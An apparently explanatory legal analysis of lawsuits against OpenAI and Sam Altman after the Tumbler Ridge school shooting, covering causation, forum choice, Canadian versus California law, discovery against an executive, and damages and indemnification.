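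OpenAI can argue that one more report would have made no difference to police who already knew Van Rootselaar's history. The plaintiffs can respond that officers who had once been worried enough to take guns from her home would have taken a report about gun violence seriously. The plaintiffs' argument seems stronger, but they need officers to support it.

Canadian police had legal ways to intervene. They can ask a judge for a warrant to seize weapons from someone who is a danger to others. Under British Columbia's Mental Health Act, they can also take someone to be examined who appears to have a mental disorder and is likely to endanger people, and they may rely on information from others. But Van Rootselaar used different guns from the ones police had taken and returned. A search in June 2025 would have helped only if she already had access to the guns she used, or if police attention had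 kept her from getting them later. An examination might have led to treatment or to her release the same day.

The Supreme Court of California rejected a claim because of this kind of uncertainty in Saelzler v. Advanced Group 400 (2001). Three men attacked a delivery worker at an apartment complex with a history of crime, and she sued the owners for poor security. The court ended her case before trial because she could not show that more guards or working gates would probably have stopped the attack. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have more evidence than she did, because they know who the attacker was and what the police knew about her. They still need evidence of what a report would have led to and why its effect would have lasted eight months.

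If, as the September plaintiffs allege, Altman only ratified someone else's decision, he can raise a separate causation argument that his approval made no difference because the decision would have stood without it. The plaintiffs would have to answer that he could have reversed the decision and that a careful person in his position would have done so.

### What longer testing might have changed

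The GPT-4o claim requires a longer chain of events. A jury would have to find that more testing would have revealed a problem with how the model handled violent users, that OpenAI would have fixed it, and that the fix would have lasted through a year or more of updates. It would also have to find that Van Rootselaar would then have received different answers, and that those answers would have stopped her or at least not pushed her towards the attack. A jury could believe that Altman behaved badly in May 2024 and still reject one of these steps.

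The second account matters much more to the design claim than to the claim about the police. A call to the police in June 2025 might have brought officers to her home before she had much chance to use a new account. The design claim depends on what ChatGPT told her and when. If the worst advice came after GPT-5 became the default, the plaintiffs will need to show that she was still using GPT-4o or that GPT-5 had the same defect.

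OpenAI is also likely to argue that Van Rootselaar was dangerous before she used ChatGPT. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company made a similar argument about Adam Raine, saying that he had shown serious risk factors for years beforehand and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. An existing illness does not rule out liability, because a harmful product can make a vulnerable person worse. But the plaintiffs would have to show that ChatGPT did make Van Rootselaar worse. The logs due for release on December 8 should give the first good evidence of whether her plans developed in those conversations or she already had them.

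## Which country's courts will decide, and what evidence Altman must give

In September 2026, OpenAI asked Judge Corley to let the courts of British Columbia hear the cases, so a California jury may never see the logs. Its motions rely on forum non conveniens, a doctrine that lets a court give up a case when another country's courts are better placed to hear it. A move to Canada could change the law that applies to Altman, how the plaintiffs can use his apology, and how their lawyers can question him.

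### The September and November motions

Press reports attribute the September motions to OpenAI, so it is unclear whether Altman joined them. He did join the next attempt, on November 18, when lawyers for OpenAI and Altman asked Corley to dismiss all the suits, by then 41, including one by the local school district. McIntyre reported that the lawyers compared conversations with chatbots to books and video games, which the First Amendment protects, and argued that neither defendant had a duty to warn the police.

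Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relied on the Tarasoff case in an October filing, comparing ChatGPT to a therapist. The defendants replied that neither they nor ChatGPT was a licensed psychotherapist under California law. That is true, but the reply doesn't fully answer Stacey, who wants the court to extend a therapist's duty to a new kind of relationship.

These arguments would help Altman and OpenAI equally. Altman alone could also argue that the plaintiffs have not alleged enough about what he did himself. McIntyre's account of the motion does not mention this argument, but it would be surprising if his lawyers never used it.

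The two sets of motions are in tension. In September OpenAI said the cases raised "significant issues of British Columbia law," while in November it relied on the US Constitution and California law. Defendants may make alternative arguments, but Altman probably could not use the First Amendment defense if the cases moved to Canada. A Canadian judge would not apply the American constitution, and Canada's own guarantee of free expression does not apply directly to lawsuits between private parties.

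No ruling on either set of motions had been reported by December 5. Corley may decide the forum question first, because the US Supreme Court held in Sinochem v. Malaysia International Shipping (2007) that a judge can do so before reaching the merits. The order matters because the families can sue again in Canada if she dismisses the cases as belonging there, but a ruling that the defendants owed them no duty could end those claims for good.

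Faisal (2026) reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* that the plaintiffs will file amended complaints on December 8 that quote the conversations at length. An amended complaint replaces the original, so the defendants may have to file their motions again.

### How a judge decides whether to give up a case

OpenAI has to persuade Corley that another court is available and could give the plaintiffs an adequate remedy. She then decides how much weight to give the plaintiffs' choice of California. Finally, she weighs the convenience of the parties and witnesses, and the interests of California and British Columbia in the dispute. OpenAI succeeds only if the balance strongly favors British Columbia.

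The leading case is Piper Aircraft v. Reyno (1981). A small plane crashed in Scotland, killing six Scots. The representative of the passengers' estates sued the American makers of the plane and its propeller in the United States, and admitted doing so because American law was more favorable. The US Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of her case. It said a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court deserves less respect than an American's, and that less favorable foreign law carries much weight only if the remedy abroad is so poor that it is no remedy at all.

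That is bad for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, who are suing from Canada over a shooting there. In a November 5 filing, they argued that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some families with little more than funeral costs. The argument may help those families, but the standard is hard to meet. In Lueck v. Sundstrand (2001), the federal appeals court that covers California let a plane crash case go to New Zealand, even though the law there barred the passengers from suing for damages. The court reasoned that a state scheme compensated them. Gebala survived, so the wrongful death rules do not affect her claim.

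#### Where the witnesses are

OpenAI argues that California courts cannot subpoena the witnesses in British Columbia, according to MLex. The plaintiffs reply that nearly everyone involved in reviewing Van Rootselaar's account was in California.

Both sides are probably right, because they are addressing different questions. Most of the evidence about what OpenAI knew is in California, while most of the evidence about what the RCMP would have done with a report is in British Columbia.

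OpenAI has a good reply in the New Zealand case. The appeals court reasoned that the defendants could bring their American evidence to New Zealand, but an American judge could not compel much of the evidence in New Zealand. OpenAI could similarly promise to send its documents and current employees to Vancouver. But it cannot promise this for people who have left, such as Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, who may know who set the launch date of GPT-4o.

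The location of witnesses is less decisive than either side suggests, because courts can help each other obtain evidence. A judge in California can ask a Canadian court to take testimony from a police officer, and a federal statute lets a judge in San Francisco order someone who lives there to give evidence for a foreign lawsuit. These procedures are slower than an ordinary subpoena, and the jury usually gets a transcript or video instead of a live witness.

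#### Whose dispute it is

OpenAI told the court that British Columbia's interest in understanding the tragedy "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state," as Weichel quoted it. That argument is harder to make because British Columbia is itself suing in California. Its premier, David Eby, also said the September plaintiffs had his government's full support, the Winnipeg Free Press reported.

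A government's preference does not settle where a case is heard, however. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, the Indian government sued the American company in New York on the victims' behalf, arguing that India's own courts could not handle the case. Judge John Keenan dismissed the suit in 1986, and India had to sue at home.

Keenan relied partly on evidence that Indians working in India had run the plant. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have a better case for staying in a U.S. court, because OpenAI's leaders apparently made the referral decision in California. They can also cite Ravelo Monegro v. Rosa (2000), in which Dominican baseball players said a scout for the San Francisco Giants had sexually abused them in their own country. A judge in Corley's district dismissed their suit on forum grounds, but the appeals court reversed the dismissal,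 calling the doctrine "an exceptional tool to be employed sparingly."

When Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train ChatGPT, OpenAI argued that the case belonged in an American court. Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected its appeal in November, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026). OpenAI's two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because a copyright case raises different issues, but they make it harder to believe that the company is mainly concerned about which court is most convenient.

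The outcome of the forum motion is uncertain. The plaintiffs seem to have a slightly better argument, because the decisions they complain about were made in California, but OpenAI can find considerable support in the American cases on foreign accidents.

### What Altman's presence changes

Altman lives in California, so its courts clearly have jurisdiction over him. That doesn't defeat OpenAI's forum non conveniens motion, since the doctrine applies only when a court could hear the case. But OpenAI has to show that British Columbia's courts can hear the claims against every defendant, including Altman.

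British Columbia's courts might be able to hear the claims against Altman without his agreement. Under the province's jurisdiction statute, a court can presume that it has a sufficient connection with a case about a tort committed there, and Canadian judges often treat negligence as occurring where the victim was hurt. Altman could object that everything he allegedly did happened in San Francisco.

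Altman can remove the problem by agreeing to be sued in British Columbia. American judges commonly make that agreement a condition of dismissal, along with a promise not to argue that the plaintiffs waited too long to sue. If Altman refused, the plaintiffs would have a good argument that British Columbia was not an adequate alternative. He would probably agree, since he and OpenAI have been working together on their defense.

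Altman's presence as a defendant also affects where the important evidence is. The claim against him depends on what he knew about the account and whether he overruled the people testing GPT-4o, and hardly anyone in Tumbler Ridge can testify about either. If Corley dismissed him first, more of the remaining dispute would concern the police and the shooter's life in British Columbia, which would somewhat strengthen OpenAI's forum argument.

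#### The suit that Gebala's family dropped

Gebala's parents first sued in British Columbia's Supreme Court, a trial court, on March 9, 2026. They alleged that OpenAI had "specific knowledge" that the shooter was using ChatGPT to plan a mass casualty event, according to The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). The family did not sue Altman until it moved the claim to California.

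OpenAI can use this history to argue that the family once thought British Columbia's courts were good enough. The plaintiffs can answer that they had not yet sued Altman at that point, and that people may change their minds about where to sue. Dropping a suit in British Columbia does not normally prevent someone from starting another, so the family could probably sue there again if Corley sent them back.

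### Altman's liability under Canadian law

Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, Corley may have to apply some Canadian law. Under California's method for choosing between the laws of two places, she would consider whether the laws differ, whether each place has a real interest in applying its own, and which place's interests would be harmed more if she didn't apply its law. She can choose differently for different issues.

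A judge in British Columbia would have less choice about which law to apply. In Tolofson v. Jensen (1994), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a tort is generally governed by the law of the place where it occurred. The shooting and the injuries happened in British Columbia, so its law would probably apply.

Canadian law would not give Altman much extra protection just because he is an officer. In London Drugs v. Kuehne & Nagel (1992), a case from British Columbia, two warehouse workers damaged a transformer while moving it. The Supreme Court of Canada held that they owed the owner a duty of care even though they were doing their employer's work. (They escaped paying most of the loss because of a limit in the storage contract.)

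Ontario's Court of Appeal applied similar reasoning to management in ADGA Systems v. Valcom (1999). A company accused a director and two employees of a competitor of luring away its staff, and the court let it sue all three personally. They could not avoid the claim just by saying they had acted for their company. An earlier Ontario ruling, ScotiaMcLeod (1995), seems more protective of directors. It let investors sue executives who had allegedly misled them in person, but not directors who had only sat on the board.

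Like judges in California, Canadian judges have been more willing to hold officers liable for physical injuries than for financial losses. In Hall v. Stewart (2019), Alberta's Court of Appeal held a director personally liable to workers hurt when a staircase collapsed, because his own careless work had caused the collapse. Altman's alleged role is less direct. A judge in British Columbia would not have to follow the Ontario or Alberta rulings, but they suggest that in either country the main question would be what Altman himself did.

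The bigger difference could be the duty to act. In Childs v. Desormeaux (2006), a guest left a private party drunk and hit another car, killing one person and paralysing another. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the hosts had no duty to protect people on the road from him. OpenAI and Altman would cite this to argue that they had no duty to protect the town from a user.

But the court distinguished the hosts from bars, which do have such a duty, partly because bars profit from selling alcohol and can monitor how much customers drink. OpenAI profits from ChatGPT and was monitoring Van Rootselaar's conversations, so it looks more like the bar. The comparison works less well for Altman, who would be like the head of a large chain of bars. The plaintiffs would still need to show that he knew about Van Rootselaar, or had some personal responsibility for how staff dealt with dangerous users.

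### Whether the plaintiffs could use his apology

Under British Columbia's 2006 Apology Act, an apology is not an admission of fault, and a court may not accept it as evidence of fault or consider it when deciding who is liable. This applies even if the apology implies that the speaker was to blame. In a British Columbia court, the plaintiffs therefore could not use the apology in Altman's April letter to prove that he or the company was negligent.

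It is less clear whether the Act also protects plain facts stated alongside an apology. This probably matters little here, because OpenAI had already admitted that it didn't report the account.

American federal courts have no equivalent rule. The hearsay rule generally keeps out statements made outside court, but it does not stop a plaintiff from using a defendant's own words against him. This is one advantage of suing Altman personally, though the plaintiffs could still use the letter if OpenAI were the only defendant, because he was speaking as its chief executive.

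California's narrower protection covers expressions of sympathy to people hurt in accidents, but not admissions of fault. A federal judge would normally follow the federal rules of evidence anyway. If Corley applied British Columbia's law to negligence, Altman's lawyers might argue that the Apology Act also applied, because it restricts how a court may decide liability. The plaintiffs would reply that the Act is a rule of evidence, and they would have the better argument on whether the letter can be admitted.

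But the letter would prove little, because Altman did not say in it what he knew at the time. It would be most useful as a starting point for questions, such as when he first heard of the account and who told him. The Apology Act would not stop the plaintiffs from asking those questions in British Columbia either.

Federal rules generally prevent plaintiffs from using later safety improvements to prove negligence, because companies would otherwise have a reason not to make them. This would likely apply to OpenAI's looser criteria for reporting users, under which the company said it would now report the same account. The plaintiffs could still use the change for another purpose, for instance if OpenAI claimed that it could not have used the looser criteria earlier.

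### What Altman would have to answer as a party

The plaintiffs could get some of Altman's evidence in discovery even if he were only a witness, but suing him gives them tools they cannot use on people who aren't parties to the case.

An interrogatory is a written question that a party must answer under oath. Each party can normally send another up to 25, although a judge handling 41 suits would probably organise a common set. The plaintiffs could ask Altman when he learned of Van Rootselaar's account, who told him, and whether he had ever approved or rejected a report to the police about another user. His lawyers would help him write careful answers, but he could lose credibility if a document later proved them false.

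The plaintiffs can also ask Altman to admit specific facts, for example that he knew before February 10, 2026, that OpenAI had banned a user for discussing gun violence. If he didn't respond within 30 days, the court would normally treat the fact as true. He could deny it, or say that he had made a reasonable inquiry and still did not know. If he firmly denied it, the plaintiffs would at least know what they had to disprove.

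Whether Altman is a defendant also affects how the plaintiffs can get documents. OpenAI must hand over relevant emails and messages that it controls, but it may say that it has no right to search its chief executive's personal phone or private accounts. As a defendant, Altman would have to search those himself for relevant messages. If he were not a defendant, the plaintiffs would need a subpoena, and a judge would give more weight to the burden on him.

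The plaintiffs can also question Altman in person and under oath in a deposition, which normally lasts up to seven hours. They could subpoena a witness to a deposition too, but if a party disobeys an order to testify or produce documents, the judge can even treat the disputed facts as proved against that party.

#### Conversations with OpenAI's lawyers

OpenAI could use attorney-client privilege to withhold some of the most important messages. According to Jason Kwon, the company's legal department helps define the standards for reporting users. If a company lawyer told Altman about the account while giving legal advice, OpenAI could refuse to disclose that conversation.

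Attorney-client privilege protects what a client and lawyer say to each other, but not the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court explained in Upjohn v. United States (1981). Altman would still have to say whether he knew that his staff wanted to call the RCMP. He would also have trouble arguing that he relied on the lawyers' advice if OpenAI kept that advice secret. OpenAI could waive the privilege to help him, but it might then have to reveal advice that hurt the company.

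#### Discovery in British Columbia

Altman would have to answer questions in British Columbia too. A party there can usually question an opposing party under oath for up to seven hours, but written questions require consent or the judge's permission. Questioning people who aren't parties also generally requires permission, so Altman's status as a defendant would matter even more. If he weren't a defendant, the plaintiffs could normally question only one representative of OpenAI, and if they chose Altman, they couldn't question Kwon in the same way.

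The public would probably learn less from a lawsuit in British Columbia than from one in the United States. Parties in British Columbia may not use evidence from discovery outside the lawsuit unless the court permits it or the evidence comes out in open court. Parties to an American lawsuit have more freedom to publish what they obtain, unless the judge orders them to keep it confidential.

Corley could try to preserve American discovery by making it a condition of sending the cases to Canada. The judge in the Bhopal case required Union Carbide to provide American-style discovery in India, but the appeals court removed that condition because it bound only one side. That ruling came from New York and does not bind Corley, but it is a reason to expect her either to ask both sides to agree to American-style discovery or to leave discovery to the Canadian court.

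### How far the apex rule would protect him

Judges sometimes stop plaintiffs from questioning a company's most senior executives. Under the apex rule, they consider whether the executive has unique, first-hand knowledge of the dispute and whether the plaintiffs have already tried less intrusive ways to get the information. Without this rule, anyone with a grievance against a large company could harass its chief executive or threaten a deposition to extract a settlement.

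The rule has exceptions, even for an executive who is only a witness. Elon Musk was not a defendant when the family of Walter Huang, who died in a Tesla while using its Autopilot driver-assistance system, sued the company in a California state court. Tesla said Musk could not remember the details of statements attributed to him about Autopilot, and suggested recordings of him might be fake. In 2023 the judge tentatively ordered Musk to testify for up to three hours, because he was the best person to say whether he had made the statements.

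It is much harder to use the rule to protect a defendant accused of his own wrongdoing. The plaintiffs say Altman ratified the referral decision and overruled people who wanted to test GPT-4o for longer. If so, he has unique knowledge of what he understood at the time. It would also be unfair to let him deny the allegations at trial without first answering questions about them.

Judges disagree about whether the rule should apply to an executive who is a party. Some worry that if it does not, plaintiffs could get around it by naming the chief executive as a defendant. Corley could reasonably tell the plaintiffs to question the safety team and Kwon before Altman, or limit the time and topics of his questioning. She might also pause discovery until she decides the motions to dismiss, although the federal rules do not require her to.

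If Corley dismissed the claims against Altman but kept those against OpenAI, the apex rule would make it harder for the plaintiffs to question him. They would probably have to start with the employees who debated the account and the executives they reported to. If any of them gave evidence that the request to call the police had reached Altman, the plaintiffs would have a strong reason to question him and could also ask Corley to make him a defendant again.

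## The billion-dollar figure and who would pay

The billion-dollar figure that news outlets have attached to the Tumbler Ridge litigation comes from the plaintiffs' lead attorney, Jay Edelson, not from the complaints. On April 29, 2026, the day the first seven suits were filed, he told reporters what his firm expected to seek from a jury: "we'll certainly be asking for more than a billion dollars." He meant US dollars, according to CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

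In M.G. v. Altman, Gebala's lawyers name no sum and leave the amount to be decided at trial. Broadcasters shortened Edelson's remark to a "$1B lawsuit," as in a video caption in CP24's *Tumbler Ridge families seek US$1 billion in OpenAI lawsuit*. That wording makes the figure sound like a demand in the court papers.

### Whether the figure covers all seven suits

Edelson probably meant the billion-dollar figure to cover all seven suits together. He brought up Gebala's injuries "for example," and CFJC Today described the billion as what the families would seek in their California action. But he is not reported to have explained how he reached the number or how the families would divide it.

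The suits are separate, and one jury may not hear them all. If Judge Corley held a trial in Gebala's case alone, the jurors could not compensate the other families. Asking them for $1 billion would be much more ambitious than asking for $1 billion across seven suits, or about $143 million each.

The plaintiffs have not publicly changed the figure since. When thirty students and staff sued in September, their lawyers asked for "historic" damages but gave no number. British Columbia and the local school district have sued too, so the total is probably higher now.

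The figure may not have grown in proportion to the number of suits, because many of the September plaintiffs are suing over distress from what they saw. In Thing v. La Chusa (1989), the Supreme Court of California held that someone who witnesses another person's injury can recover for the distress only if the two are closely related. Students and teachers could avoid this limit by showing that the shooter also put them in danger.

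Edelson said a billion dollars would not make "a big dent" in OpenAI's finances, and that his main goal was to get a dangerous product off the market. The billion-dollar figure is best understood as an opening position and a message to the company, not a forecast.

### What a jury could award

Economic loss covers measurable financial losses, such as medical costs and lost earnings. For a child as badly injured as Gebala, it could include decades of care and most of a working life's income.

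British Columbia is asking only for this kind of money, along with a court order. Bot Mutiny reported that, besides the cost of the new school, the province wants to recover the cost of mental health care and other effects of the shooting. Reidar Mogerman, a lawyer working with the province, told CP24 (2026) that these were "out-of-pocket costs," different from the damages the victims could claim. Although these costs are easier to calculate than damages for pain, they are not necessarily easier to recover. In the Southern California Gas Leak Cases (2019), the Supreme Court of California refused to let businesses near a huge gas leak sue for lost income alone, because negligence law generally does not cover purely financial losses. The province will need to explain why its costs are different.

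Non-economic loss includes pain, emotional distress and disfigurement. In a wrongful death case it also includes the relatives' loss of companionship, but not their grief. A jury has no formula for non-economic loss and has more freedom here than in any other part of the award, so much of any billion-dollar request would probably have to come from it. Christopher Robinette, a law professor in Los Angeles, told CFJC Today that California caps wrongful death awards only in medical malpractice cases.

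To win punitive damages, a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing evidence," a higher standard than the rest of her case, where she only has to show that her account is more likely than not. Malice includes "despicable" conduct by someone who knows he is endangering other people and deliberately ignores the risk. paNOW quoted John Rice, the plaintiffs' Vancouver lawyer, accusing OpenAI of "reckless disregard for public safety." Recklessness is not quite enough under the California statute, because the defendant has to be aware of the danger.

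The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI knew proper safety measures would reduce its market share. They also say that it gave users clear instructions for opening new accounts, and that this made its ban on Van Rootselaar misleading. If OpenAI did tell users it had banned for violence how to return, a jury could be very angry. But OpenAI did close the account, and its staff debated whether to call the police, so jurors could conclude that they took the risk seriously but made a bad decision.

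### How the defendants would divide the bill

When defendants are jointly and severally liable, each owes the whole amount. The injured person can collect all of it from whichever defendant has the money, but only once. The defendant who pays can then try to recover part of it from the others.

California voters narrowed this rule in 1986. Under section 1431.2 of the state's Civil Code, defendants are still jointly and severally liable for economic loss, but each owes non-economic loss only in proportion to their own fault. A jury can also assign a percentage of fault to someone the plaintiff has not sued. In Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter (1991), a man attacked a customer in a bar's parking lot, and the jury put 75 percent of the fault on the attacker and 20 percent on the bar. The California Court of Appeal held that the bar owed only 20 percent of the non-economic loss.

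For example, suppose a jury awards an injured student $40 million for economic loss and $200 million for non-economic loss, and finds Van Rootselaar 70 percent at fault, OpenAI 25 percent and Altman 5 percent.

| | Share of fault | Economic loss owed | Non-economic loss owed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Rootselaar | 70% | Not a defendant | Not a defendant | Nothing in this suit |
| OpenAI | 25% | $40 million | $60 million (its own $50 million plus Altman's $10 million) | $100 million |
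| Altman | 5% | $40 million | $10 million | $50 million |

As Altman's employer, OpenAI owes his share as well as its own. The student could collect $100 million in total, because OpenAI's debt already includes everything Altman owes. The other $140 million is Van Rootselaar's share of the non-economic loss, and her estate is unlikely to have it. The student would then collect less than half of a $240 million verdict, and plaintiffs who won a billion dollars could fall short of the full amount for the same reason.

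If Altman were found 5 percent at fault, he could owe more than a fifth of the award, because he would be liable for all of the economic loss. If the province won against him, he could owe the full price of a new school.

He could owe even more if the jury found that he had acted intentionally. In B.B. v. County of Los Angeles (2020), a man died after sheriff's deputies restrained him. The jury assigned 20 percent of the fault to one deputy, who had committed battery, and set the non-economic loss at $8 million. The Supreme Court of California held that the deputy owed all $8 million, because section 1431.2 does not reduce the liability of someone who commits an intentional wrong. If the plaintiffs won their aiding-and-abetting claim, which is unlikely, they could cite this ruling to argue that Altman owed the full $240 million in the example.

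### Why Altman's conduct affects what OpenAI owes

OpenAI's liability for its employees' acts does not automatically extend to punitive damages. Under section 3294(b) of the Civil Code, a corporation owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent personally acted with malice, authorised or ratified the malicious act, or knowingly employed someone unfit and ignored the danger. A managing agent is someone with enough independent authority to shape company policy.

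Because Altman is chief executive, the plaintiffs could seek punitive damages from OpenAI if he knowingly approved a malicious decision not to call the police, even if they collected nothing from him.

This may explain why Rushlow's lawyers, whose complaint Bond quoted, used the word "ratified" to describe Altman's part in the referral decision, even though it makes causation harder to prove. Section 3294(b) uses the same word. In College Hospital v. Superior Court (1994), the Supreme Court of California said that a company ratifies an act in this sense only if its leaders actually know about the conduct and how outrageous it was. No public evidence shows that Altman had that knowledge.

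The plaintiffs could lose their whole case against Altman and still win punitive damages from OpenAI. It would be enough if Jason Kwon or another senior executive made the decision with the necessary state of mind. The same is true of the GPT-4o launch if Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, refused the testers more time. Altman is the most convenient person to link to the company's decisions because nobody can dispute his rank.

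To get punitive damages from Altman, the plaintiffs would have to prove that he personally acted with malice. A jury sets a separate amount for each defendant, so he would not owe a percentage of OpenAI's punitive damages. California also requires evidence of a defendant's finances before a jury can award punitive damages, so Altman's personal wealth would become an issue at trial.

### How large punitive damages could be

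The US Constitution limits punitive damages. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), a couple had won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages from an insurer that treated them badly over a car accident claim. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award. It said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and that when the compensation is already large, an equal amount may be the limit.

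Under the strictest version of this rule, Gebala would need about $500 million in compensation to reach $1 billion. At nine to one she would need $100 million, but a judge would be unlikely to allow that ratio on top of so much compensation. The Supreme Court also told judges to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, and whether it caused physical harm or showed indifference to people's safety. These factors would help her, but they would not remove the limit.

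A jury also cannot punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the case. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), a smoker's widow won $79.5 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court sent the case back because the jury might have been punishing the company for harming other smokers. Jurors in Gebala's case could consider the other victims when judging how badly OpenAI behaved but could not add damages for each of them.

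In California, the families of the dead generally cannot get punitive damages on a wrongful death claim. The victim's estate can seek them through a survival claim, but only if the victim had a claim before she died, which is difficult to establish if she died instantly.

Even then, the estate's compensation may be small, because a child killed within minutes has no medical bills or lost wages before death. A temporary California rule, in effect since 2022 and extended by the legislature in 2025, also lets estates claim for the victim's pain before death. A strict ratio of punitive damages to compensation could still allow lower punitive damages for killing a child than for injuring one.

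California judges have tried to avoid that result. In Romo v. Ford Motor (2003), three members of a family died when their Ford Bronco rolled over, and the jury awarded $290 million in punitive damages. The California Court of Appeal reduced this to about $23.7 million but recognised that an estate's compensation is a poor measure of the harm when someone has died. The families could therefore get more than a simple multiple of that compensation would allow. Still, the size of the cut in Romo is a reason not to expect a billion dollars.

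### Who would pay a judgment against Altman

If Altman lost, OpenAI would probably pay. Most large companies agree to indemnify their executives, which means covering their legal costs and any judgment against them. Delaware law, which governs OpenAI's main companies, lets a corporation indemnify an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests, or at least not harming them. Losing a lawsuit does not by itself prove that an officer failed this test.

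The company can pay Altman's lawyers during the case, provided he promises to repay the money if he turns out not to qualify for it. If he wins, the company must reimburse his legal expenses. If he loses, directors who are not parties to the suit can decide whether he acted in good faith, or they can leave the question to independent lawyers or the shareholders.

A finding of negligence would probably not stop OpenAI from paying. Altman could have been careless about testing GPT-4o and still have believed in good faith that launching early was good for the company. A finding of malice would be harder to reconcile with good faith, and OpenAI's directors would have to explain to shareholders why the company should pay damages meant to punish Altman.

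His exact indemnification rights are not public. During the events in the complaints, OpenAI ran much of its business through limited liability companies, and Delaware gives those companies even more freedom to write their own indemnification terms. More may come out when OpenAI sells shares to the public. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported that the company had filed its first paperwork confidentially. A public filing would normally explain how the company indemnifies its officers and describe any lawsuits important to investors.

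#### Insurance

Directors' and officers' insurance may not help much here, because these policies mainly protect executives against claims by shareholders and regulators and usually exclude claims for physical injury or death. Companies buy general liability insurance for those claims, and it normally covers executives too when they are doing their jobs. Nobody outside OpenAI and its insurers knows whether the company's policies exclude harm caused by AI.

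The amount of insurance is also a problem. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. One source said the figure was much lower, but everyone the newspaper spoke to agreed that the cover fell far short of the possible losses. That was before the shooting, when OpenAI already faced multibillion-dollar copyright claims. The company had considered using investors' money to insure itself.

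Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by the insured person's "wilful act," although it can cover negligence. California's courts also forbid insurance for punitive damages, because they would do little to punish the defendant if an insurer paid them.

The two limits do not always apply together. In Peterson v. Superior Court (1982), a drunk-driving case, the Supreme Court of California held that an insurer could pay the victim's compensation but not the punitive damages. If a jury found that Altman had consciously ignored a danger but had not meant to hurt anyone, his insurer might still have to pay the compensation.

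He might also avoid California's limits if a court decided the dispute with his insurer under Delaware law. In RSUI v. Murdock (2021), an insurer refused to cover the chief executive of California-based Dole Food after a judge found that he had cheated shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court applied Delaware law because Dole was a Delaware corporation, and held that insurance could cover fraud. Delaware also allows insurance for punitive damages. But the Dole case involved directors' and officers' insurance, and a judge might treat a general liability policy differently.

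#### Whether OpenAI could afford it

A billion dollars would be about 0.1 percent of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March 2026, but the company cannot spend its valuation. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on December 1 that OpenAI was trying to raise up to $20 billion, having cut its target from $30 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. A billion-dollar judgment would use up 5 percent of that $20 billion. OpenAI could still pay, and the plaintiffs would have little reason to go after Altman's personal property unless the company refused to pay his share.

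### What Canadian law would allow

The plaintiffs could expect far less money under Canadian law, which is one reason they fought to stay in California. In *Andrews v. Grand & Toy* (1978), a case about a 21-year-old man paralysed in a car accident, the Supreme Court of Canada limited damages for pain and suffering to C$100,000 except in unusual cases. It reasoned that no amount of money could make up for such an injury. The plaintiffs' Canadian lawyers say in Tumbler Ridge Lines' *Thirty more lawsuits against OpenAI* that inflation has raised the cap to about C$470,000.

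The cap does not apply to economic loss. The judges in the Andrews case wanted injured people to receive the full cost of their care. Gebala could therefore still win many millions of dollars in British Columbia, but she would lose the chance of a huge award for pain and suffering.

Families of the dead could lose more. The lawyers say parents of children who died usually recover nothing under British Columbia's Family Compensation Act. The Act mostly compensates relatives for lost financial support, and a 12-year-old does not normally support her parents. The lawyers also say the estates cannot sue OpenAI for damages, which is slightly too broad. An estate can recover some expenses from before the death, but it cannot claim for the victim's pain or the income she would have earned.

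Canadian courts also award punitive damages less generously. The lawyers put Canada's largest such award at C$1.5 million. That figure seems to leave out Quebec, where a judge ordered three tobacco companies to pay a large group of smokers C$131 million in punitive damages. The province's appeal court upheld the award in 2019. The lawyers' figure may still be a fair guide to what one plaintiff could expect in British Columbia, which has a different legal system from Quebec's.

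Canadian law is better for the plaintiffs on shared liability. In British Columbia, defendants who contribute to the same injury are generally each liable for all of it, including pain and suffering, if the victim was not at fault. OpenAI and Altman could not subtract Van Rootselaar's share of those damages, as they could in California. Because of the cap, this would rarely make up for what the plaintiffs lost.

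Even if the cases stay in San Francisco, OpenAI could ask Corley to apply the Canadian limits. The plaintiffs have a good answer in Hurtado v. Superior Court (1974). A man from Mexico died in a car crash in California, and the drivers wanted the court to apply Mexico's low limit on damages. The Supreme Court of California refused, because the limit existed to protect Mexican defendants and the drivers were Californians. The plaintiffs can argue that British Columbia has no reason to protect a California company and its chief executive, especially when the province is itself suing them. OpenAI can reply that the Hurtado crash happened in California, while the shooting happened in British Columbia.

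## How often technology chiefs are sued personally, and what happens

Shareholders, governments and business rivals often sue executives personally, but people hurt by a large company's product usually sue only the company. That may be because the company can pay a judgment by itself. OpenAI probably could, so suing Altman as well adds little to what the plaintiffs could collect. Lawyers and reporters often say that technology chiefs are rarely sued personally, which is roughly right for injury suits. Altman, however, is now a defendant in at least 50 lawsuits over harm that ChatGPT allegedly caused.

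Nobody knows exactly how often technology chiefs are sued personally. US federal courts sort civil cases by subject, not by the defendants' job titles, so counting these suits means reading the complaints.

### Lawsuits in which naming an executive is normal

In a typical shareholder suit, investors say they paid too much for their shares because executives misled them. US securities law makes people liable for their own false statements. It can also make those who control a company liable for its violations unless they acted in good faith. An executive's control of the company therefore matters much more in a securities case than in an injury case, where the plaintiff has to show that the executive took part in the wrongdoing.

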